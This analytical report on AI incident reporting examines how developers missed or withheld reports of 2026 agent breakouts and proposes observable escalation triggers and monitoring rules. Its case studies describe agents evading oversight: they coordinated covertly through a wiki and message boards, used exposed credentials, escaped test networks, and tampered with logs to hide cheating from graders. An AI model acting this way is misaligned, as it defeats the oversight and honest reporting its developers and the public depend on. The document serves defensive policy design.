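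The calculation leaves out the main reason to search, which is to prevent the next break-in. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI's announcement and published the results within a week, although no victim had connected the intrusions with an AI company. Fear of a $1 million fine doesn't easily explain this, which counts against a purely cynical account of developers. Still, Anthropic had not searched before OpenAI's announcement, even though the safety benefits that justified a search in July also existed in April.

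### Wilful blindness and collective knowledge

Courts have two ways of treating a company as knowing something that it says it didn't know.

Wilful blindness covers people who avoid learning a fact because they suspect it is true. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness is not enough.

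This would apply to a manager who suspects that agents have escaped a test and orders staff not to open the transcripts, but not to a company that left transcripts unread because it thought the test was sealed, which is how Anthropic describes its position before July. The doctrine becomes more demanding as incidents become public. A company that runs hacking tests, and reads that three developers' agents broke out of similar ones, has more reason to suspect that its own logs show escapes. Even then, the doctrine requires a deliberate step to avoid finding out, and never getting round to a search may not qualify.

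Collective knowledge is the combined knowledge of a company's employees. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank did not report it. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The appeal court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies compartmentalise knowledge and should not escape liability by doing so.

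Critics object that adding up innocent people's knowledge can make a company guilty when nobody in it did anything wrong. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a federal appeal court in Washington rejected this way of proving that a contractor had knowingly made false claims, since it might combine harmless information held by employees who had never been in contact. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein went further in *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), arguing that the Bank of New England case was really about wilful blindness and that later readers had made too much of the judge's remarks on adding up employees' knowledge.

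The objection is strong where a law punishes a guilty mind. It is weaker for a duty like Illinois's, which depends only on whether the developer has learned facts that would support a reasonable belief, because facts are easier to combine than intentions. The signs that separate teams at OpenAI saw in May and June look much worse together than individually.

But collective knowledge only combines what employees already know, so it cannot supply a judgment that none of them made. In the Bank of New England case, once the cheques were added up, anyone who knew the rule could see that it applied. At OpenAI, someone with every fact would still have had to judge whether agents were deceiving the company and whether this materially increased catastrophic risk. Collective knowledge also doesn't help when nobody has read the transcripts. Anthropic's staff knew nothing about the break-ins in April,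 so there was no knowledge to combine.

### The German wiki

The best public evidence of a developer staying silent after recognising an event concerns DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September 2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to the site, starting in May. Researchers found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. The agents had traded ways to cheat on tasks, get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

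Satter and Seetharaman report in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had probably given the agents hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post on it. The agents then found old sites where an unusual command could leave a message.

The day after the first report, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had done this. It did not say when it found out, and the evidence on that varies in strength.

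| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board | OpenAI's own statement | Confirmed |
| OpenAI employees visited the site | Traces of visits, found by the researchers | Likely |
| OpenAI knew by June and cut off the agents' access | Activity stopped abruptly around the time of such visits | Inferred |
| Officials had known for weeks before 4 September | Two unnamed people | Reported; OpenAI has not given a date |
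| Legal advisers and others resisted a wider investigation | Four unnamed people | Reported; OpenAI calls claims that its legal team discouraged investigation "false" |

The inference about June depends on whether the visits came before or after the activity stopped. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the activity stopped after the visits, which suggests that employees saw it and intervened. Seetharaman and Satter place the repeated visits after the episode, which would fit an investigation that began later. One researcher counted 18 other sites that agents used between May and July, so if OpenAI did act in June, it did not stop the behaviour everywhere.

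Nolan adds that executives pressured employees to keep quiet. That goes further than Seetharaman and Satter, whose sources described resistance to widening an investigation. Limiting an investigation, whether for bad reasons or because investigators are busy with a larger breach, is different from ordering employees to say nothing.

A congressman had already asked OpenAI about similar events, specifically how often its models had obtained unauthorised access to the internet from training or test environments (Casar, 2026). OpenAI's reply of 31 August acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not describe or count them. The footnote may not refer to the wiki, but it shows that somebody at OpenAI knew of something relevant from those months and chose how much to tell Congress, so a failure to notice does not explain the missing detail.

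OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report the episode. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it, and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that none of the American transparency laws would have. The European position is less clear. Constantin (2026) finds in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that a wiki full of agents fits neither the security breaches nor the serious harms for which the EU's code sets deadlines. Yet OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

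If the report reached the regulator before 4 September, somebody at OpenAI had recognised the event as possibly reportable, and the company was silent only towards the public. If it arrived afterwards, publicity may have prompted it.

OpenAI's explanation was that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment, as Satter reported. On 16 September it published a voluntary standard, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, also describe a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The lack of a standard reasonably explains confusion about which regulator to tell, but it does little to explain a failure to contact the owners of the affected sites. The man who hosts DseWiki said on 9 September that he had not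 heard from OpenAI, though the site's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

The difference between OpenAI's responses to the Hugging Face and wiki incidents fits the incentive model well. Hugging Face had called in law enforcement and held evidence pointing to OpenAI, so exposure was likely, and OpenAI announced its responsibility within about a day of finding the link. Nobody outside OpenAI had connected the company with the wiki until late August, and OpenAI said nothing publicly until Reuters reported the incident. But the Hugging Face incident was also more serious. It was a break-in at another company, while Satter and Seetharaman describe the wiki incident as closer to spam, although one security researcher thought the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

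Familiarity may also have mattered. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". People who conceal something usually think it is unusual. This employee seems to describe something closer to the drift at NASA, where staff saw events clearly but no longer thought they were unusual.

### Fear of speaking

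On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

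The public record does not settle which account is right, or show that any of the three was trying to report an event that a law covered. The case is better evidence of what may discourage future reports than of why past ones are missing. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, colleagues have watched three people who plainly recognised safety problems lose their jobs in a dispute involving an outside evaluator. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An engineer with a half-formed suspicion may now want to be much surer before mentioning it.

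Whistleblower laws are meant to remove that fear, but they apply only once an employee believes there is a danger or a violation. SB 53 protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information reveals a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. An engineer who thinks an agent has hit a bug has no such belief. One who finds the bug odd, and annoys a manager by asking about it, may not have a strong enough belief to be protected. The anonymous internal channel that the act requires large developers to provide has the same limit.

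For the same reason, surveys that ask AI staff whether they know their company's reporting channels can measure only part of the problem. An engineer may know where to send a concern but not recognise an event as something to report. A more useful survey would describe an event and ask engineers what they would call it, before asking whom they would tell and what they would fear.

### Recognised, and judged below the threshold

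Sometimes staff recognise a danger and escalate it, but the developer makes no report because someone with authority decides it does not meet the threshold. OpenAI's handling of one ChatGPT account is a clear example.

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged an account for content about violence, and OpenAI banned it. In February 2026, the account's holder killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, two of them relatives at the family home and six in an attack on the secondary school. The Associated Press reported that month that OpenAI had considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided against it. Its rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it had not identified credible or imminent planning. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees had discussed the account, and some had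 urged the company's leaders to tell the police.

Almost every step worked. Software flagged the conversations, people read them, several understood what they might mean, and the question reached people who could decide it. Training engineers to recognise danger would therefore have changed nothing. A stricter AI incident law might not have helped either, because the case also fell outside Gomez and colleagues' criteria.

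OpenAI concluded that its threshold had been wrong. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI later in February, it said it had made its referral criteria more flexible, partly because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a date to a chatbot. It would have referred the account under the new criteria.

It is easier to argue for a lower reporting threshold after a massacre. Many people write violent fiction or vent their anger to a chatbot, and a lower threshold would send more of their conversations to the police. One case cannot show how many harmless users OpenAI would have had to report to catch the attacker. It does show that a company's narrow definition of what to report, like a narrow definition in a statute, can keep people from reporting a danger they have recognised.

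### What would tell the explanations apart

Records written at the time are again the best evidence.

| Explanation | What messages and tickets would show | What should increase reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Failed recognition | Staff discuss the fault and its repair, never a duty to report | Clearer triggers, even if penalties stay the same |
| Weak incentives | Managers or lawyers discuss the duty and the cost of disclosure | Larger fines or more outside detection, even without training |
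| Chosen ignorance | Someone proposes a search, and a manager refuses because of what it might find | Leniency for companies that search |
| Fear | Employees share worries privately but not through formal channels | Protection and anonymous channels |
| Narrow law or policy | Someone decides, with reasons, that the event falls outside the definition | A wider definition |

The evidence outsiders can obtain is likely to favour failed recognition as the explanation. Engineers' tickets are ordinary business records, but discussions about whether to disclose often involve lawyers, and a company can usually keep legal advice confidential. An outsider who gets only the tickets would see engineers fixing faults but no discussion of whether they had a duty to report them, even if one took place.

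A regulator could test this with an amnesty that gives companies 30 days to report old incidents without penalty. If reports arrived in the first week, before anyone could have searched years of logs, the companies must already have known about the events. If reports arrived only after long searches, or in response to a plain list of examples, the companies had probably failed to report earlier because they hadn't recognised the events. The amnesty would reveal little about events the law doesn't cover, because companies would still have no duty to report them.

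On the public evidence, no single explanation covers all the 2026 cases. OpenAI's handling of early signs of the July attack fits a failure to recognise or escalate them, and Tumbler Ridge fits a high reporting threshold. The wiki case seems to combine silence and narrow law, but the balance between them depends on dates that OpenAI and the Commission have not published. Among Washington's employers, missing reports were more closely associated with incentives than with ignorance of the rules.

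### Remedies that pull against each other

A legislature that suspects concealment will want heavy fines. These work best on events a company already knows about, but they can also give it more reason to avoid discovering others, as in the invented search. That incentive is weaker if the law treats a company that looked, found something and reported it much more leniently than one whose incident an outsider exposed. Some companies will then escape punishment for serious failures because they reported them in time, which regulators may find hard to defend to the victims.

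If the reporting deadline runs from when any employee learns the facts, companies no longer benefit from leaving engineers untrained, but their lawyers have a reason to worry about what engineers write down. A cautious company might tell staff to describe only technical symptoms in tickets and avoid words such as "deception" or "escape". Its records would then lack the words that might have led a colleague to recognise the event as reportable.

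Wider definitions would have brought the wiki, and perhaps the Hugging Face break-in, clearly within the law. They also produce more borderline cases, and an engineer who escalates twenty of them without getting a response may stop escalating them. Protection for employees conflicts least with the other remedies, but it can do little until somebody suspects that there is something to report. Clearer triggers help employees recognise such events, but they also make it harder for a company to claim that nobody knew. A company that wants to keep that excuse therefore has a reason not to tell its engineers plainly that they must escalate an agent on an outside network.

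## Writing triggers that describe what an engineer can see

An engineer should be able to tell whether a trigger applies by looking at a screen. "A model deleted part of its own log" meets this standard, whereas "a model deceived its developer" requires the engineer to judge what the model was doing and why. The engineer escalates the deletion, and specialists then work out whether it was deceptive and whether any law requires a report.

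Under this design, engineers escalate listed facts without judging their cause, severity or legal status. A small team that includes lawyers, security staff and alignment researchers then decides whether the event is reportable. A company could adopt this design under SB 53 immediately, without any change to the statute. Other industries already use versions of it, and some of those versions have failed in ways AI developers can learn from.

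### What other industries require people to report

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) lists the events that people in civil aviation must report. Many of the entries are only a few words long:

- "Any rejected take-off"
- "Hard landing"
- "Wildlife strike including bird strike"
- "Any use of crew oxygen system by the crew"

A pilot who rejects a take-off has to report it even if the cause was trivial. Other entries require judgment. Misreading an instrument, for example, is reportable only if it endangered someone or could have. Like SB 53, the list uses the phrase "Loss of control" without defining it. But it also includes stall warnings and unusual bank angles, so a pilot who isn't sure whether the crew lost control will usually have a more obvious event to report.

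The Commission arranged the list by who uses it, with separate annexes for flying, maintenance and design, air traffic services, and airports. The annex on flying groups events by the activity in which people normally observe them, such as preparing the aircraft or taking off, with a warning that an event still counts if it happens at another time. An AI company could similarly give on-call responders, evaluation staff and contractors their own short lists.

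Some evidence from the United States suggests that people do report plain events of this kind. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems, compared with the 14% of harm events that hospital staff reported in 2008. However, a bird strike often leaves a dent or a carcass and is rarely anyone's fault, so clear wording can explain only part of the difference.

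Regulators of automated driving have a problem closer to that of AI developers, because it can take months to establish whether software contributed to a crash. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, sets reporting criteria that a company can apply without deciding whether the software was to blame. A company must report a crash on a public road if the automated system was running at any time from "30 seconds immediately prior to the commencement of the crash" until the crash ended, and if the crash had one of a few plain outcomes, such as a death, someone being taken to hospital for treatment or an air bag deploying.

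The company has five days to report after receiving "notice", which the order defines broadly. An allegation in a news report is enough, even if the company hasn't verified it. The company therefore can't delay the deadline by delaying its investigation, as it might under a narrow reading of "discovering" in SB 53. If some facts are missing when the report is due, the company files what it has and updates the report later.

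Companies have still made mistakes with these triggers. Under earlier versions of the order, NHTSA found that some had classified driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, or the reverse. The difference matters because some crashes, such as those in which a vehicle is towed away but nobody is hurt, are reportable only if the system was fully automated. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports objects that the current version drops some previously required reports and does not meaningfully address under-reporting. The order offers a way to avoid arguments about causation, but it covers only crashes, so it does not offer a way to catch near misses.

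The World Health Organization's rules combine automatic triggers with judgment. A country must report a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza, in the words of a WHO briefing, "irrespective of the context in which it occurs". For most other events, officials answer four questions, set out in *Global Public Health Security*:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
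- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on trade or travel?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. Officials must also assess every case in an intermediate group of epidemic-prone diseases, but need to report it only if the answers require it. This is a good model for most AI incidents, because a company that saw one would have to assess it before deciding whether to tell a regulator.

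*Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) explains that the four questions are for officials whom each state appoints as its contact point. The doctor who sees the first patient does not normally answer them. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) concludes that making the criteria more prescriptive and training the people responsible for reporting could improve the results.

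Of these industries, American nuclear plants have the lowest threshold for reporting. Federal rules require them to identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality". In practice, anyone on site, including a contractor, can file a condition report about anything from a leaking valve to a wrong label. A screening group sorts the reports by importance, and specialists check whether any must go to the regulator, so the person who files a report doesn't need to know the reporting rules.

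This moves the difficult judgment to the specialists, who can also get it wrong. The companies that failed to report defective parts under Part 21 had usually found the faulty part but misread the rule. Screening groups can miss a pattern. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, workers filed condition reports about boric acid deposits and about air filters that clogged unusually often, and staff dealt with each symptom as it arose. In 2002 they found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor.

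The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms, aims to prevent this by requiring firms to add together smaller incidents that share a root cause. The detailed rules treat incidents as recurring if they happen at least twice within six months with the same apparent root cause. The act also sets numerical thresholds for computer failures. Besides the limits on duration and share of users, Gomez and colleagues list more than 100,000 affected clients, two or more affected member states and costs above €100,000.

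Grouping by root cause works only after someone has found the cause. OpenAI's staff saw a message board in May, a port sweep in June and an outage in July. These looked like three different problems, so staff might not have grouped them, but all three involved Artifactory, the internal software package service. An AI company could instead group events by something visible from the start, such as the test, the model or the shared service involved.

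### SB 53's deception category as five triggers

SB 53's deception category depends on judgments that an on-call engineer is poorly placed to make. A company could give its engineers this instruction instead:

*Escalate within one hour if any of these happens, even during a test and even if nobody was harmed.*

1. *Network:* a model reaches, or tries to reach, a network address that is not on its run sheet.
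2. *Messages:* separate runs exchange messages or files through a channel that is not on the run sheet.
3. *Access:* a model uses a password, token or account that is not on the run sheet.
4. *Outside change:* a model posts, uploads or alters something on a system outside the company, and the run sheet does not allow it.
5. *Records:* a model deletes, alters or fakes a log, a transcript or a test result.

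The run sheet is a short list of what a particular run may use. Without one, an engineer often can't tell whether a model has used something it wasn't allowed to. OpenAI's research environment allowed some runs but not others to browse the internet, so the same web request could be routine in one run and a breach in another. The engineer should treat anything the sheet does not mention as forbidden, since otherwise any omission could become a reason not to escalate.

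The specialists then apply the legal definition, with each question going to the people best able to answer it.

| Part of the legal definition | Who can answer it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Alignment researchers | The model's transcript |
| Subverting controls or monitoring | Security staff | System logs and settings |
| A test designed to elicit the behaviour | The person who designed the test | The test plan |
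| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The team that writes the company's risk assessments | Earlier assessments and comparable events |

A lawyer then uses the answers to decide whether the event must be reported. The team has to work quickly, because in Illinois the 72-hour reporting period may already have started when the engineer escalates the event. A screening group that met once a week could miss the deadline even if the engineer did everything right.

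### When each trigger would have fired

OpenAI's account of the events before the Hugging Face break-in gives dates for most of these behaviours. It is less complete about what staff saw, which matters because a trigger cannot prompt a report until someone sees the event.

| Trigger | First event with a published date | First known sighting by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 8 May: an agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed | About 26 May |
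| Messages | 12 May: an agent left a note asking for a file, and others were finding such notes by the next day | About 26 May |
| Access | 13 May: an agent used someone's Hugging Face token, which it had found exposed in public | 5 July: responders found an unauthorised account |
| Outside change | 26 May: agents wrote a file to a Hugging Face repository | 19–20 July: responders found files that agents had stored outside OpenAI |
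| Records | None | None |

An engineer with this list would first have had to escalate around 26 May, when an internal team saw both the message board and forbidden internet access. That was about 46 days before agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The same two triggers would have applied again on 27 June, when responders traced a port sweep to a hacking test and connected it with the message board. The engineer would still have had to escalate after tracing the sweep to a test, because the triggers apply during tests under the new instruction.

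The specialists might well have decided in May that no law required a report. California's emergency office did not think even the July break-in met SB 53's threshold. But the specialists would have had a dated record of the message board and a reason to ask the test's designers about it. When the sweep led responders to the same board a month later, the same team would have received reports of both events. The leaders who handled the July outage might then have learned about the board from that team.

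The records trigger is the closest of the five to the legal idea of deception, and it has no date. OpenAI's later investigation found that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, apparently to hide their cheating from automated graders. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately used. An engineer waiting for clear evidence of deception would probably have seen nothing to escalate before the break-in, even though two simpler triggers applied in May.

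This list benefits from hindsight. It is easy to write triggers that catch an incident after reading a detailed account of it, and few people in April 2026 would have thought to include separate runs leaving one another notes. The other incidents offer a slightly better test. At the UK's AI Security Institute, the agents had permission to use the internet, so the network trigger would have missed them, but their attempt to put malicious code into a public project would have counted as an outside change. The edits to the German wiki would also have counted, since the agents could apparently read websites but not post on them. In Anthropic's tests, Claude met the network trigger as soon as it reached the open internet, but the trigger would have made no difference because nobody was reading the transcripts. These incidents were also public before the list was written, so only future incidents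 can test it properly.

### OpenAI's planned triggers

OpenAI announced in August that it was developing its own escalation triggers. They will cover behaviour such as attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and bypassing third parties' security controls. The company plans to define which behaviours staff must escalate, how to respond at each level of severity, and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart.

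The first two examples are similar to the network and message triggers, and would have applied to events on 8 May and 12–13 May. It is less clear when the third would have applied. Agents used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, but it is debatable whether they got around a security control or only used access that someone had left open. An engineer could apply the plainer access trigger without deciding which.

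The main risk in OpenAI's plan is the severity levels. The on-call staff who advised on 27 June that there was no need to stop the test may have misjudged the severity of the port sweep. The same mistake could happen again if the first responder assigns the level and the lowest level allows the test to continue without anyone else reviewing the event. In the hospital studies, staff reported severe harm no more reliably than mild harm, so there is little reason to rely on staff to pick out the worst events. A company needs to rank events somehow because it can't respond to all of them at once, but the specialists could do the ranking after the engineer escalates an event.

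Arnold and Llerena propose changing the law to make unexpected information and signs of advanced capability reportable. Loss of control and deception would still be sufficient grounds for a report but would no longer be necessary. They argue that a wide definition is reasonable if the report is short and simple, and that the narrower definitions in today's laws could apply to more burdensome disclosures.

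The proposed wider law would have made the July break-in more likely to count as reportable, but an engineer would still struggle to judge during an outage whether an event showed advanced capability. The five triggers would help the engineer, but they would not require the company to tell the government about anything SB 53 leaves out.

### What a low threshold costs

A list that catches more reportable events also catches more harmless ones. Suppose a company's staff see 10,000 anomalies a month, of which five are reportable. The engineers escalate 90% of the reportable events, and 2% of the harmless ones because they look similar. These figures are invented, but reportable events are probably at least this rare. The number of events that reach the specialists is:

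0.90 × 5 + 0.02 × 9,995 ≈ 204

Only four or five of the 204 are reportable. Screening all 204 at 20 minutes each would take the specialists about 68 hours a month, less than half of one person's working time. That total depends heavily on how often engineers escalate harmless events.

| Harmless events escalated | Events to screen each month | Share that are reportable | Screening time |
|---|---|---|---|
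| 0.5% | 54 | 8.3% | 18 hours |
| 2% | 204 | 2.2% | 68 hours |
| 10% | 1,004 | 0.4% | 335 hours |

A frontier developer can easily spare 68 hours a month, but keeping the specialists attentive is harder. Only about one in 45 of the events they review is reportable, and people who search for rare targets tend to become stricter about what they accept. Volunteers who searched pictures for tools missed 30% of the tools when only 1% of the pictures contained one. If the specialists dismissed 30% of the reportable events, the company would correctly identify about three of its five.

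The engineers may also lose interest. If 20 of them share the 204 escalations, each sends about ten a month and has one turn out to be reportable every four or five months. An engineer who hears nothing back will probably conclude that escalating events is pointless. A short reply explaining what the specialists found would take little time and would also teach the engineer what to look for.

The words "or tries to reach" in the network trigger would probably cause much of the extra work. OpenAI found that one of its models increasingly probed its surroundings as training went on, so a company could see large numbers of blocked attempts. But if it removed these words, it would miss early warnings such as the failed attempt on 8 May. It could instead escalate successful attempts immediately and review blocked ones in batches, looking for new methods or a sudden increase. NHTSA similarly requires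 companies to report serious crashes within five days but gives them until the following month to report minor ones that involve only property damage.

Banks have long experience of over-reporting. They must tell the authorities about transactions that might involve money laundering, and may be fined if they miss one, but usually face no penalty for reporting an innocent customer. Előd Takáts modelled how banks respond in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). As fines for missed transactions rise, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are less and less suspicious. Investigators then have more reports but find it harder to tell which matter, so very high fines can make enforcement worse.

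Takáts found that American data were consistent with this model, although a rise in reports could also mean that banks had become better at spotting suspicious transactions. He suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. Charging engineers would be a bad idea because they already have too little reason to speak up. His argument applies better to the specialists. If a law punishes a company heavily for missing a reportable event and never for sending a useless report, its lawyers may forward all 204 events to a state office without the staff to read them.

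Vague rules also allow companies to report too little. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear requirements about safety defects by denying that problems were related to safety. One of these problems later led a manufacturer to recall its cars. Wei and Heim recommend a threshold low enough to capture most new hazards without producing too many reports of doubtful value, but they do not think the evidence shows which definition of AI incidents would achieve this.

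### Events that nobody thought to list

Any list of triggers is based on the incidents known to the people who write it. AI agents do new things every few months, so engineers trained to escalate what is on the list could overlook newer kinds of incident. A precise list may make this worse, because an engineer who finds no matching entry could take that as permission to close the ticket.

To remove part of the problem, triggers should describe what the model achieved and leave out the technique. OpenAI's agents at first left messages in files, but after the company rebuilt Artifactory in July, the agents wrote them in folder names instead. A trigger that mentioned suspicious files would have missed the new method, while one about separate runs exchanging messages covers both.

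Narrow technical exceptions cause similar problems. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data. Companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI company that exempted "events inside a sandbox" would similarly risk failing to report an agent's escape from the sandbox.

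Some events will still fit no trigger, so a company can add a general category for anything unexplained or surprising. The WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* similarly requires officials to assess events of potential international concern even if they have "unknown causes or sources", so they can report a new disease before anyone has named it.

Surprise is an unreliable trigger by itself because it depends on what people are used to. NASA's engineers were no longer surprised by damaged O-rings. At OpenAI, the responders on 27 June had an explanation for the port sweep, so they may not have found it surprising. The specific triggers would have caught the sweep, but a company also needs a general category, which might catch a new behaviour that everyone finds strange.

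The general category also works better as a question that someone else can answer. Engineers asked whether an event surprised them may not want to admit that it did. The form could instead have them ask the run's designer, "Did you intend the model to do this?" If the designer says no or can't be found, the engineer escalates the event. Asking the designer gives the engineer a fact to record and involves the person most likely to know what the model was supposed to be doing.

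The list will also need pruning. Arnold and Llerena point out that some kinds of event become less important to report once people understand them, and they want regulators to be able to adjust the rules. A company can revise its own list much faster, but removing a trigger because it fires too often can amount to the drift that Vaughan described. Anyone who removes a trigger should compare current events with the original rule and write down why the behaviour is safe, beyond the fact that it is common.

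Open channels can catch some of the events that triggers miss. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting because each has gaps. It found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Members of the public have already helped in AI incidents. Outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki, and a volunteer maintainer refused the malicious code from the UK institute's test.

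### Where to put the questions

Companies usually teach reporting rules in annual training. An engineer who took the course in January may not remember it during an outage in July, so it seems sensible to put the triggers in the forms engineers fill out while they work.

The evidence that prompts during work beat training is weak. Nobody appears to have compared the two for AI incidents. In medicine, a 2009 Cochrane review by Kaveh Shojania and colleagues covered 28 studies of on-screen reminders shown to doctors as they worked, and found that the reminders improved compliance with recommended care by a median of 4.2 percentage points. Another Cochrane review that year, by Louise Forsetlund and colleagues, found a median improvement of about 6 points from educational meetings. The two reviews covered different tasks, so they don't show that training works better, but they also don't support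 the idea that prompts can replace it.

Prompts may help more with rare events than these averages suggest. Doctors in the studies mostly had to remember familiar tasks, such as ordering a test or giving a vaccine, whereas an on-call engineer may never have seen a reportable event. The routine safety checks in the hospital audit also suggest that asking a fixed question at a fixed time helps. But people who see the same question on every ticket may learn to tick "no" without reading it. A company could limit this by showing the question only on tickets that involve a model's actions.

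The incident ticket is the most obvious place to ask about the triggers. The question should list all five by name instead of asking whether the event is "legally reportable", which would return that decision to the engineer. "Can't tell" should count as yes. The question should appear both when someone opens the ticket and when the engineer closes it, because important facts often emerge in between. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders started with a port sweep and learned about the message board only by investigating, so the answer to a question asked only at the start would not have included it.

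A second set of questions belongs on the form for shutting down a run, because stopping it can destroy evidence and the pressure to restore service leaves little time to think about what happened. The form should ask why someone stopped the run, whether any trigger applied, and whether the transcripts and logs are safe. The form for restarting the run should list any escalated events that the specialists have not yet resolved. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over a server. With this form, if someone had escalated the message board in May or June and it was still unresolved, whoever approved the restart would have had to read about it first.

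Agreements with contractors such as Irregular, which built test environments for Anthropic, need the same wording. An agreement could give the contractor the list of triggers, a named contact at the developer and a reporting deadline in hours. It should also specify who reads the network logs, because events may go unreported if each company assumes the other is reading them.

NHTSA's order is a useful example of how to divide the duty to report. When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle or its equipment, each must either report a crash or make sure that another has done so. One report is enough, but a company cannot excuse its failure to report by saying it assumed another company had. Many of the Washington employers that used temporary workers assumed that the temp agency had recorded the workers' injuries, and the injuries went unrecorded.

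## Automated detection and tests of whether people notice

A trigger works only if someone sees the event, and nobody saw most of the 2026 break-ins as they happened. Developers have since automated much of the detection with software that can scan far more logs than engineers can read. But software misses events too, and people still decide what to do about many of its alerts, so a company also needs ways to measure what its staff overlook.

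### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and eventually wants to cover every task in which a model can use tools. The monitoring software checks the reasoning a model writes as it works, and the actions it takes, for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get round safeguards.

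When a monitor finds something worrying, the system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The teams then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

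The new rule reverses the default. On 27 June, the hacking test would continue unless someone saw a need to stop it, and the on-call staff saw none. Now a responder who is unsure has to pause the test, without needing to recognise the event as serious, let alone reportable.

A pause within 30 minutes of the 19 July alert would probably have stopped agents from reading 956 secrets from a service that stores credentials and taking control of an underlying server. Both happened more than two hours after the alert, before responders began stopping the tests. However, OpenAI describes the pause rule as part of its reasoning monitoring, and this alert came from a conventional security tool, so the rule might not cover a similar alert today.

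The rule also depends on what counts as a false flag. In June, the responders correctly traced the port sweep to a hacking test. They could have called the flag false because no intruder was involved, or true because something was sweeping the network. If they had called it false, the new rule would have changed nothing. It would be safer to call a flag false only if the behaviour did not happen or the run sheet allowed it.

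OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. It reached this conclusion after studying the incident, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the monitors raise. Responders who get dozens of false pages a week may start clearing them out of habit. Engineers could also pause a run and stop a reportable event within half an hour without ever mentioning it to a lawyer, unless the company sends every paused run to the specialists who make legal determinations.

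### Searching 481 million transcripts

Live monitoring cannot find events that staff have already missed. To look for those, Anthropic ran a simple search for signs of internet access across 481 million transcripts, then had Claude review the 1.9% that the search flagged.

A simple search takes little enough compute to run on every transcript, but it can't distinguish a harmless web address from a break-in. A language model often can, but it uses much more compute per transcript. When the two are run in sequence, the scan misses any break-in that either stage misses. If the first stage catches 90% of break-ins and the second catches 80% of those, the scan finds only 72%.

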